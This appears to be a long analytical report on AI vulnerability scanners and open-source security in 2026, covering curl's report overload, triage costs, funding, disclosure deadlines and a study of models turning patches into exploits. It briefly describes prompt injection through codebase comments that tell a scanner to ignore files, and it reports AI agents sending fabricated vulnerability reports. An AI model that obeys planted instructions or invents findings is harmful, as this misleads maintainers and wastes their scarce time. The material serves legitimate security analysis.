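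Sild also disagreed with Ashley and Snyk about where the bottleneck is. "Fixing vulnerabilities has never been the issue," he told webhosting.today. In his experience, the fix exists and people don't install it. Patchstack has a commercial interest in this view because it sells "virtual patching", which adds a rule that blocks attacks on a known flaw without changing the site's code. He described the roughly 90 per cent of websites that have at least one vulnerability as the company's potential market. Still, he sees a great many unpatched websites, and his disagreement with Ashley affects which remedy would work. Helping maintainers makes sense if triage is the slow step, but faster fixes won't protect websites that don't install them.

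Woodruff thought attackers would gain more than defenders. He told CSO Online that discovery "just went asymmetric" because defenders get suggestions that a person has to review, whereas attackers can search at machine speed and skip the review. Attackers still have to build a working exploit, but they can discard failed attempts and may not care if the exploit breaks somebody's program, while maintainers have to get every patch right for every user.

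Woodruff also said that any attacker with a similar model could find the same 500 flaws "right now", but this was a guess. Two scans of the same code can turn up different flaws, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily find the same ones, but might find others just as useful.

Whether attackers gain as much as defenders depends partly on who can read the code. Techzine's *Claude can now scan for complex vulnerabilities, but who will find them?* suggests that attackers could use the tool on open-source libraries or leaked company code. A bank that scans its private software has an advantage because outsiders don't have the source code. The maintainer of an open-source library has no such advantage, and neither does the bank for the open-source libraries its software uses.

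Merritt Baer, chief security officer of Enkrypt AI, made a more measured version of the argument. "Offense and defense are converging in capability," she told VentureBeat. She said the difference lies in oversight, and that an organisation that can't audit and limit its own use of such a tool has added a risk. Her company has an interest in this view, since it sells software for monitoring and restricting AI systems. VentureBeat interviewed more than 40 heads of security and found that formal rules for AI scanners were rare.

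Her advice is sensible for a company that runs the tool on its own code, but it doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, because criminals don't need an audit trail. Oversight also takes staff time, which lowers *h* in the queue arithmetic unless the company hires more people.

Peter Dohr wrote *AI-Driven Code Analysis* while he was a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that has no security product to sell. He argued that the tools help experts find weaknesses faster whether they mean to repair or exploit them, so both sides will speed up and the balance between them will stay much the same. But even if both sides benefit equally in finding weaknesses, the balance could shift, because AI may speed up writing exploits more than installing patches, or the reverse.

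### What source code cannot show

Even a perfect code scanner would miss many security problems. CSIS notes that it is hard to tell from source code alone whether attackers can exploit a flaw in a live system, because that also depends on configuration, login procedures, the surrounding infrastructure and what users do. A finding can therefore look worse than it is. For example, a picture library may crash on enormous images, but an attacker may have no way to trigger the crash if the website rejects every upload above two megabytes before it reaches the library. A system can also be vulnerable when its code is sound, for example because an administrator has left the default password on the database.

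Anthropic accepted part of this at launch, which is why each finding has a confidence rating. The threat model it added in October supplies some of the missing context, but the customer still has to know that context and describe it.

CSIS also warned that the scanning itself can be attacked. Through *prompt injection*, an attacker can hide an instruction in a codebase, such as a comment telling the model to ignore a certain file, and the model may follow it. The CSIS article cites research in which such attacks on AI coding assistants often succeeded and many defences stopped fewer than half of the sophisticated ones. Open-source projects are more exposed than most because they accept code from strangers.

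Baer's own narrower objection was that most intrusions come from misconfigurations, not zero-days. She gave VentureBeat no figure. Pixee claims, also without a source, that flaws in code account for less than half of breaches. Baer, who works at Enkrypt AI, also advises AppOmni, which sells tools for finding badly configured business software. She may be right about past intrusions, but the pattern could change. If AI makes new flaws much easier to find and exploit, attackers will use them more often. Even a small share of intrusions can do enormous damage if the flaw is in a widely used library, as Log4Shell was.

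Pavel Gurvich made a similar point in Globes' *Claude Code reshuffles the cybersecurity deck*, saying that vulnerabilities often lie outside the code and that only an active test of the running system will reveal those. His company, Tenzai, sells AI agents that perform such tests. He also thought Anthropic had built the tool mainly for its own benefit, because it sells an AI programmer that customers will hesitate to use if they think its code has many vulnerabilities.

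Forrester saw Anthropic's motive the same way. Anthropic earns money when Claude writes code and again when Claude checks it, and its warning of a race gives customers a reason to sign up soon. None of the critics had an interest quite like that, but most had a reason to say a scanner wasn't enough.

### Four questions of fact

Much of the dispute comes down to a few quantities that people can measure. Imagine that defenders and attackers are looking for the same flaw with equally good models, and that each needs *D* days to find it. The defenders start *L* days earlier. After finding the flaw they need *F* days to fix it and *I* days to get the fix installed. The attackers need *E* days to build a working exploit. Users are then exposed for

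(*D* + *F* + *I*) − (*L* + *D* + *E*) = *F* + *I* − *E* − *L* days,

or not at all if the result is zero or less. The search time *D* cancels out. If a fix takes 30 days, installation 40 and an exploit 10, and defenders have a head start of two weeks, users are exposed for 46 days whether the search takes a year or an hour. Anthropic was relying on a large *L*. Ashley and Snyk were worried about *F*, Sild about *I*, and Woodruff thought *L* was already close to nothing.

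1. Can open-source maintainers handle the findings? If reports arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them, *F* grows with the queue. Anthropic expected its self-checks and drafted patches to prevent that, and Ashley called the capacity of maintainers the practical ceiling on the whole effort.

2. Do patches arrive before attacks? An attacker who starts from a published fix doesn't have to search at all, but he has to finish his exploit before users install the fix. Anthropic's case needs most users to win that contest. Sild says they lose it.

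3. How close are attackers' abilities to those of defenders? This decides both the head start and the time needed to build an exploit. Anthropic thought there was still time for defenders to get ahead, while several critics thought attackers had the same models already.

4. Does fixing flaws leave fewer for attackers to find? The sum above follows one flaw, but software contains many. The launch post's hope of "a higher security baseline" depends on the supply of serious flaws running down as people fix them. Plotnik and Snyk expect AI-written code to keep adding more, and a stronger model may find flaws in old code that the last one missed.

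## Can open-source maintainers handle the findings?

Anthropic expected its free tools to reduce maintainers' work, while Ashley and Snyk expected the extra findings to add to their backlog. Both happened in 2026, and the result for each project depended largely on who had checked the findings before the maintainers saw them.

### What maintainers get for free

The research preview was free for maintainers, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out embedded security scanning for Claude* reports that all testers had to promise to scan only code their company owned, and not open-source projects. Taken literally, that would have excluded the maintainers Anthropic had just invited, since the code of many projects belongs to many contributors. Anthropic presumably wanted to stop strangers from scanning other people's projects. The only figure for uptake is "hundreds of organizations", which CRN's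 *Anthropic Launches Claude Security* also gives, and it doesn't separate maintainers from companies. Few volunteer projects have the Enterprise plan that the hosted product now requires.

A week after the launch, Anthropic made a broader offer. Willison (2026), in *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers*, reported that core maintainers could have six months of Claude Max 20x, a subscription that normally costs $200 a month. Their project needed 5,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub or a million monthly downloads from npm, the main store of JavaScript packages. Dataconomy gave a limit of 10,000 recipients and a closing date of 30 June. At list price the offer was worth $1,200 a person, or $12 million if all 10,000 places were filled.

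The current version of Anthropic's offer gives six months of Claude Ultra and is easier to qualify for. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Thank you for everything you ship*, people can qualify with either 200,000 monthly downloads or 100 accepted contributions to other people's projects in a year. After the six months, those who had a paid plan resume paying for it, and everyone else returns to the free plan. OpenAI made a similar offer in March, with six months of ChatGPT Pro and conditional access to its own security scanner, according to Willison's *Codex for Open Source* (2026). Both subscriptions are for general programming. Maintainers can use Anthropic's to run the security add-on for Claude Code, but not the hosted product's Mythos scans.

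OSS Scanner, which uses Anthropic's strongest models, is the nearest thing to a free version of those. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, it is for established projects that matter to infrastructure or to users' security, and brand-new projects usually don't qualify. A core maintainer signs up by sending a pull request, or proposed change, to Anthropic's repository. Daniel Stenberg, founder of the data-transfer program curl, noted in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that curl's request went in at the end of October and was number 1191. That suggests strong interest in the first three weeks, but the number of enrolled projects is probably a good deal lower than 1191, because GitHub numbers requests, corrections and complaints together.

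The scans are free, but maintainers have to check the findings themselves. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* principles, Anthropic aims to send human-reviewed reports where it can, at a pace that suits the maintainers. But people have reviewed only a small share of its candidate vulnerabilities, and in October Anthropic named its own capacity for human review as the bottleneck. OSS Scanner skips that review and sends findings straight from the model. This shifts the work from Anthropic to the maintainers, which is reasonable if they have time to spare. Anthropic recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Most of the volunteers it wanted to help in February, who have no security staff, are not in that position.

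### Your own scan, and other people's

A maintainer who scans her own project can choose when to scan, leave out unused code, and stop when she has enough work. In August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, scanned 230 of its repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5 and passed the results privately to the projects concerned. Repairs were already under way when its staff published their account, *Security scanning at Foundation scale*.

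Other people can still find flaws in code that its maintainers have already scanned. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing further in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed no findings. AISLE, the start-up that had found the OpenSSL flaws, then ran its own system on curl and sent 29 reports, six of which became CVEs. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) advertises AISLE's product, but Stenberg has also praised the company's work. Its people have found 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group, and have contributed dozens of changes to the code.

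AISLE is more helpful than most outsiders who send maintainers security reports. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) cites Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. He estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and a less popular one got one a month. By March, he said, some projects were getting hundreds at once. Some of these came from autonomous agents, and many of the people who sent reports couldn't answer the maintainers' questions about them.

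The reports later got better, but they kept coming. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same vulnerabilities. Duplicates take time too, since somebody has to read both reports closely enough to see that they describe the same flaw. A duplicate is useful only as a warning that an attacker may also have found the flaw.

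### What happened at curl

Stenberg has written about this in unusual detail. He works full time on curl with a small team of long-standing maintainers, and he estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations. Most projects have less help than curl, though they also attract fewer researchers.

At first, the problem was false reports. Stenberg analysed an example in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk he gave on 6 October. The function named in the report didn't exist, the crash never happened, and the debugger session was invented. The team was spending its days telling people that their findings weren't real. curl paid a bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities, so anybody with a chatbot could send in a guess and hope for money. Stenberg stopped the payments on 1 February 2026, nineteen days before Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, and left HackerOne, the website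 where curl had received its reports.

The false reports had almost disappeared by spring. According to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of one of Stenberg's posts, curl returned to HackerOne in March and the volume of reports doubled again. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg dates the change to about March. Robinson connects it with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's restricted programmes for security work. But Mythos Preview appeared only in April, so the increase in reports at curl probably began with models that anyone could use.

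By late May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, according to the same post, which Willison quoted. That was twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

About 15 or 16 per cent of the spring reports turned out to be vulnerabilities. *Daniel's week* for 11 April 2026 describes a typical week, in which the team received seven reports and confirmed one. Over most of the year, about another 43 per cent were what Stenberg calls "just a bug", a real mistake that doesn't endanger anyone. The rest presumably included duplicates, which he attributes to several people running the same tools, and cases where the documentation was unclear.

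A bug in a network library can look alarming but be harmless. Stenberg complains about models that try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. Often no real program would use that combination, or the failure would occur every time, so a developer would notice it immediately. He finds AI models bad at distinguishing bugs from vulnerabilities, though he adds that human reporters are too.

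Each report takes the team between a few hours and several days. The team spends most of that time understanding the problem and deciding whether it is a security issue, and the repair is usually quick. At one report a day, the work comes to 28 hours a week if each report takes four hours, and 112 hours, nearly three full-time jobs, if each takes two working days. Plotnik's estimate of 15 minutes per finding, used in the queue calculation above, is far too low for reports like these. Better AI models ended the false reports but made curl's backlog harder to clear, because the better reports take longer when nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

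Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* for 5 June 2026 that curl had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. A week later there were eighteen. The security firm Trail of Bits had also just spent a week examining curl, apparently with OpenAI's models, and left a list of 22 issues. The curl team was treating one of those issues as a vulnerability by the time of *Daniel's week* for 12 June 2026.

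The curl team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing new features and fixing neglected code. Stenberg ignored the one report that reached his private email. CVE programme rules give curl 72 hours to respond to some critical vulnerabilities, but no such case came up. Several other projects also took a break.

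The pause's effect on users is less clear. Stenberg thought it unlikely that attackers had gained from it, but admitted that nobody knew yet. A researcher who found a flaw on 1 July had to wait a month to report it, while attackers remained active.

curl's maintainers still responded quickly to serious reports. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic, using OSS Scanner before it opened to the public, reported a use-after-free in the way curl uploads data over HTTP/2, a common web protocol. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on the uploading machine. The team confirmed it within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks and released the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. It was only the third vulnerability the team had rated high since 2021. The maintainers could evidently pick out the most important report, but the hundreds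 of lesser ones were wearing them down.

Since 26 October, curl has therefore asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90 per cent of submissions in recent years were in that range. Stenberg concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, so the team still handles high-severity and critical ones in private. He described the change as a matter of survival because every key maintainer felt overloaded. In its disclosure policy, curl now also asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-generated explanations.

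On 5 November OSS Scanner sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in one email. Stenberg entered the 45 in the public tracker over several days to spare his colleagues. They confirmed five (11 per cent) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be just bugs. Three weren't bugs. Following the advice in the last report would have created the vulnerability it described.

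Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real mistake, which is a good result for a scanner whose output nobody had checked. The reports were poor as a list of vulnerabilities, although curl had recently raised its threshold for low severity and so rejected some that it might once have accepted. Some of the drafted patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix from an overlong report. After thirteen days, eleven of the bugs were still open. Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial, even though the same scanner had found the project's worst flaw in years.

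By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Earlier in the year, Stenberg had thought nearly 50 would be a record. The project did handle its findings, but it had to close for a month and give up some of its secrecy.

### The cost of reading a scan

In his October talk Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security, a vendor of security products. An AI model scanned a company's application of 1.8 million lines for $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high. If a security engineer spends half an hour on each, the review takes

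3,560 × 0.5 = 1,780 hours,

or about 44 weeks of full-time work. Contrast put the cost at $128,000, which implies a wage of about $72 an hour. Each finding costs 9 cents to produce and $36 to read, and at the end of the review nobody has fixed anything.

The half hour per finding is an assumption, and a sensible company would start with the 1,000 high-rated findings, which would take 500 hours and cost about $36,000. The example also seems to describe an unfiltered scan, and Contrast had no commercial reason to choose a tidier one. If a second pass by a model removed nine in ten findings, 178 hours of reading would remain, but that helps only if it removed the right ones.

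The dollar figure means little to a volunteer maintainer, because nobody pays her. If she has five hours a week, the 1,780 hours of work will take her almost seven years. A company that scans its own application can at least decide whether to spend the $128,000. A stranger who scans an open-source project pays only the $315 for the scan and leaves the maintainer to do the work.

### Checking before sending

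Two projects tried to move some of those hours from the maintainer to the sender. In the first, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, for vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many as it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

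The researchers had first tested the model on old Firefox vulnerabilities, and it could reproduce many of them. It might have seen those in its training data, so they moved on to the current version, starting with the part that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. Twenty minutes later the model reported a use-after-free bug. Three Anthropic researchers checked the bug, then filed a report with a patch that Claude had written and they had tested. In the meantime, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

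Checking crashes had already become the slow part of the work when a Mozilla researcher contacted Anthropic, compared methods with its team and looked at a few more confirmed flaws. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without validating each crash first. Anthropic eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports. Mozilla fixed most of the problems in Firefox 148.

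Mozilla's engineers said they trusted the reports because each came with a minimal test case (the smallest input that still causes the failure), a detailed proof of concept and a candidate patch. An engineer can run the test case in minutes and see the crash. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend giving the model a tool that checks its work, such as one that tries to trigger the old bug after a patch and then runs the program's tests to see whether anything else has broken.

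The reports to Mozilla were not much more precise than some that curl received:

| Reports | Number sent | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Firefox, early 2026 | 112 | 22 | 20% |
| Trail of Bits to curl, June | 22 | 1 (after one week) | 5% |
| AISLE to curl, August | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| OSS Scanner to curl, November | 45 | 5 | 11% |

The reports that OSS Scanner sent to curl came with reproducers, and many had patches. But a reproducer proves only that something goes wrong, so the curl team still had to decide whether each problem mattered. Mozilla had told Anthropic early on which kinds of findings it wanted, which settled much of that question before the reports arrived. Mozilla also has paid engineers to handle the reports, and it went on to fix 271 more flaws that Mythos Preview found. This arrangement would be hard to copy for a project with one volunteer,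 who would first have to find time to discuss with Anthropic which findings to send.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its parent company Microsoft tried a process that leaves maintainers with less work. GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the pilot, codenamed MDASH, cut thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, explains the steps. A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a fix before the maintainers were told about it.

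The hand-checking took about two days per project. For each report that reached a maintainer, that is roughly one hour of work if one person did the checking, or about seven hours if all seven people worked throughout. By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes were in official releases. By Anthropic's own count on 2 November, it knew of patches for only about one in eight of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported. The comparison somewhat overstates the pilot's advantage, because the pilot's six projects already had support from a GitHub fund and Anthropic may not hear about every patch. Still, the difference is large, and it fits what the maintainers said.

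A maintainer of ImageMagick, a program for editing pictures, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repair depended entirely on maintainers' limited time. In Stenberg's experience, judging a report takes a long time and fixing the flaw is quick. This is compatible with the Netty maintainer's account, because in the pilot other people had already judged the reports. Maintainers still had to add the fixes to their projects and release them, and for 85 of the 99 flaws users had no official release to install yet.

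### Money, credits and people

Microsoft employed the seven researchers in that pilot, and most projects have no one like them to help. Much of the debate about supporting maintainers is about whether AI companies should give them tools, money or staff.

The companies have given both money and tools, with a preference for tools. Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI put up a combined $12.5 million. The money goes through OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a programme that the Linux Foundation says has already made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million. According to *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, GitHub added $5.5 million to its own fund for open-source security, partly in credits for Microsoft's cloud service.

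Anthropic also gave $4 million in direct donations through Project Glasswing. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund that Anthropic set up in August. The fund pays entirely in credits for using Claude, so credits make up about nine-tenths of the two contributions combined. Credits are useful to an organisation that already employs people to patch open-source code, but they don't provide anyone with an income. They also cost Anthropic less than their face value.

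Poireault counts at least five industry coalitions announced within about two months, including Akrites at the Linux Foundation and Lightwell, a $5 billion project of IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. Lightwell covers the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use, so a library that none of them needs may get little of the money. The American government started its own clearing house for vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle, in July. Quincy Castro, head of security at Chainguard, which runs one of the coalitions, told Poireault that banks with access to frontier models were finding flaws they weren't equipped to fix.

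The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, wants companies to contribute both money and people. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) made the case for this in October, after flaws in the programming language PHP caused widespread trouble on websites. Quintin wrote that a few volunteers maintain PHP in their spare time, although much of the web runs on it. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, reached a similar view. They accept that AI-written contributions may improve as models do, but point out that a person still has to assess the additional contributions.

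Funding for open source is uneven. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024 and the Apache Software Foundation $2.4 million. Most users of open source never pay anything. Stenberg promised that customers with support contracts would get help as usual during his July pause, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did. He took this to mean that they weren't worried, though they may also have assumed that somebody else would pay.

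It's FOSS's *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security* quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel, as warning that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem. He supported the grants and was pointing out that OpenSSF also had people who could help with triage. The grants are small for the amount of triage needed. At $72 an hour, the rate in Contrast's example, $12.5 million would pay for about 174,000 hours of work, or 87 people for a year. Anthropic alone had reported vulnerabilities to 680 projects by November, nearly eight for each of those people.

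Models already build the test cases that Stenberg says used to be a hard part of reporting a flaw, and software can group many of the duplicate reports. But curl was short of people who know how others use the program well enough to judge the findings. A new engineer can confirm a crash on her first day, but she needs much longer to learn which of curl's options nobody ever combines, and the people who could teach her are already busy with the backlog.

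## Do patches arrive before attacks?

A maintainer can assess a report correctly and fix the flaw but still be too late, because an attacker may find the flaw independently or work it out from the fix. Disclosure deadlines are meant to limit how long a reported flaw is kept private. In November 2026, Anthropic and the best-known research team at Google both decided to cut their deadlines from 90 days to 30, at least for serious flaws.

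### Why the deadline was 90 days

A researcher who promises to keep a flaw secret can't pressure a reluctant company to fix it. Setting a deadline for publishing the details creates that pressure. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, has long given vendors 90 days, and it has enforced the limit against companies as large as Apple and Microsoft. After disputes over that enforcement, it added 14 days for vendors that already had a patch scheduled, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

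Willis (2021), writing for Project Zero, explained that the policy had to balance quick fixes, thorough fixes and prompt installation by users. Pressing hard for one can harm the others. A vendor in a hurry may repair only the case in the report, and a patch released on day 89 leaves users one day to install it before the flaw's details are published. Willis still thought that publishing details helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders use them to judge their own risk, check that a patch works and write rules that detect attacks.

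In 2020 Project Zero published the details on day 90, whenever the fix came, hoping that vendors would release the fix early to give users more time to install it. Vendors didn't speed up much. So from 2021, if a vendor met the deadline, the team waited until 30 days after the fix to publish the details. Willis expected to shorten both periods gradually, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the team was still using 90 and 30 in the autumn of 2026.

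In February, Anthropic's researchers doubted that the 90-day disclosure window would survive AI. Ashley answered "It won't" in an article for Futurum Group, because he expected triage and repair to lag behind discovery. If he is right, maintainers will miss the deadline and researchers will publish flaws that nobody has fixed, which is a reason to lengthen the window. But if other people with similar models will soon find the same flaws, the window should be shorter. Both arguments can be true at once, in which case no deadline avoids both problems.

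### Anthropic's unpatched findings

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its researchers reported that more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities they had found with it were still unpatched. Part of the delay came from Anthropic, since maintainers could hardly fix flaws before being told about them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that people had to validate the most severe findings before reporting them, to avoid flooding maintainers.

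By 2 November maintainers had patched about one in eight of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported. They had patched 1.7 per cent of all the candidates, which is the closest comparison with the April figure because that figure covered everything the model had found, reported or not. Neither November figure is a fair measure of maintainers' performance, since many candidates may prove false or trivial and maintainers had little time to patch vulnerabilities reported in late October.

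Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, but Anthropic knew of only 629 patches. At least 3,006 of the acknowledged flaws were therefore still unfixed, as far as Anthropic could tell. The patch count is also a little vague. The dashboard describes patches as fixes that maintainers have "created and released", but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* requires only that a patch has landed, which can happen weeks before a release. According to the same page, the number of reported vulnerabilities fell between October and November because Anthropic discovered that many of its reports duplicated its other findings and stopped counting them.

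Anthropic didn't keep to its own deadline either. In June VulnCheck noticed ten findings still unpublished after 90 days, and calculated that another 168 would reach the limit within a month. An unenforced deadline gives slow vendors no reason to hurry, but publishing a large batch of unfixed flaws would have immediately helped attackers. On 16 November Anthropic began telling maintainers of software with overdue serious flaws that it would publish those flaws in 30 days.

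### Thirty days instead of ninety

That notice was part of a wider change, which Anthropic set out in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Three days earlier, Silvanovich had announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that Project Zero would move to a 60-day disclosure deadline in February 2027 and a 30-day deadline in January 2028.

| Days | Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | Project Zero, November 2026 | Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 |
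|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until publication, high or critical flaws | 90 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Until publication, other flaws | 90 | 45 | 90 | 30 |
| Extra wait for details after a patch | 45 | 30 | none | none |

Anthropic's main reason is rediscovery, which it says it is seeing more often as models improve. A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. If the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw in any one month is *p*, the chance that it stays secret for three months is

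(1 − *p*)³.

When *p* is 5 per cent, a flaw has an 86 per cent chance of staying secret for 90 days. When *p* is 30 per cent, that chance falls to 34 per cent, but the flaw still has a 70 per cent chance of staying secret for 30 days. These values of *p* are hypothetical. Anthropic sees only the finders who report, and nobody can measure the chance that matters, which is that a hostile finder keeps quiet about the flaw.

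Project Zero worries about rediscovery too, but it also finds too many flaws to argue with each vendor about whether one counts as fixed. Silvanovich writes that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. The publication date therefore won't depend on the fix. A vendor that repairs a flaw on day 10 now has 80 days before the details appear, instead of 30, while a vendor that takes until day 85 has only five days. Much the same arrangement didn't get vendors to patch faster in 2020, so any improvement will probably have to come from the shorter deadlines.

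The two policies differ on severity. Silvanovich argues that severity shouldn't affect the deadline, because it changes how much harm an attacker can do with a flaw but not how likely he is to find it. Anthropic gives maintainers longer to fix less severe flaws. Its rule is more useful for a project that gets more reports than it has time to handle, because volunteers can use it to decide which repairs can wait. Project Zero can ignore the distinction because it reports only flaws of substantial severity.

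The vendors that Project Zero consulted feared that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users to flaws the vendors couldn't yet fix. They also objected that engineers might drop work on a dangerous flaw to fix a milder one that had a deadline, and that a vendor that saw no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in stages.

Its staged approach looks sensible given what happened in open source this year. Curl hurried, but still needed 29 days to release the fix for its worst flaw in years, and it accepted no reports in July. PHP's security team took 28 days just to acknowledge the flaws that became public in October, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduced.

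Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows for such cases. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and the maintainer's view usually prevails when the two sides disagree about severity. Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in internet standards. The seven-day limit still applies to flaws already under attack. A volunteer can easily be away for 15 days, but if a maintainer doesn't answer in that time, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator while the deadline keeps running.

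Findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, are exempt from the deadline. Anthropic didn't say which deadline applies to them instead (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). This matters to the projects that signed up for the scanner, because it sends some of them dozens of findings at a time.

### What a published fix gives away

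Turning a published fix into an attack used to take time and scarce expertise. The security company Mandiant examined 25 N-day (already disclosed) vulnerabilities in 2020 and found that 16 took a month or more to exploit. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. Those delays gave administrators time to test an update before installing it.

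In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much models shorten that time. For each of 18 security patches to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, they gave six Claude models the changed lines of code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix. The models didn't get the advisory, the original report or internet access, and the researchers removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the flaw. A crash counted only if it happened in the old copy and not in the patched one. An attack counted as a working exploit only if it read a secret that the program's own restrictions were meant to stop it from reading.

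The team then repeated the experiment with 21 patches to the Windows kernel. This was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program, automated reconstructions of its code, and Microsoft's short public advisories. Here an exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

| Model | Firefox: crashes (of 18) | Firefox: working exploits | Windows: crashes (of 21) | Windows: full control |
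|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes and its first working exploit in just under an hour. All eight exploits took roughly 12 hours. On Windows, the 18 crashes took six hours and about $2,200 in fees, and the eight exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. The older Opus 4.5 had produced only two of the Firefox crashes. In April, Carlini and colleagues had already reported a similar cost for an attack on the Linux kernel, which Mythos Preview built from a public bug report in half a day for less than $1,000.

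These times are much shorter than the time it takes to deliver an update. For an attacker who starts from the fix, the earlier formula for users' exposure reduces to *I* − *E*, the days to install the update minus the days to build an exploit. Firefox updates itself and is close to the best case, yet the first exploit could have been ready 18 days before the release that contained the fix. For Windows, the researchers used the schedule of Autopatch, Microsoft's automated update service, which takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of an organisation's machines and forces a restart on day 11. If an organisation updates in 11 days, it is usually safe when *E* is a month, but exposed for almost all of the 11 days when *E* is an hour.

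Some of the conditions favoured the models. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally refuse such work, and the times are for the best of three attempts. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone, but an attacker usually has to break out of the browser's other protections too. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run a program on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also note that real attackers have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Even so, writing the exploit was the step that used to need rare expertise, and it was the main reason defenders had weeks to patch.

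Administrators may also be putting off the wrong patches. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Microsoft based its ratings on which flaws human researchers would find worth the effort, but a model that costs a few hundred dollars per attempt can try them all.

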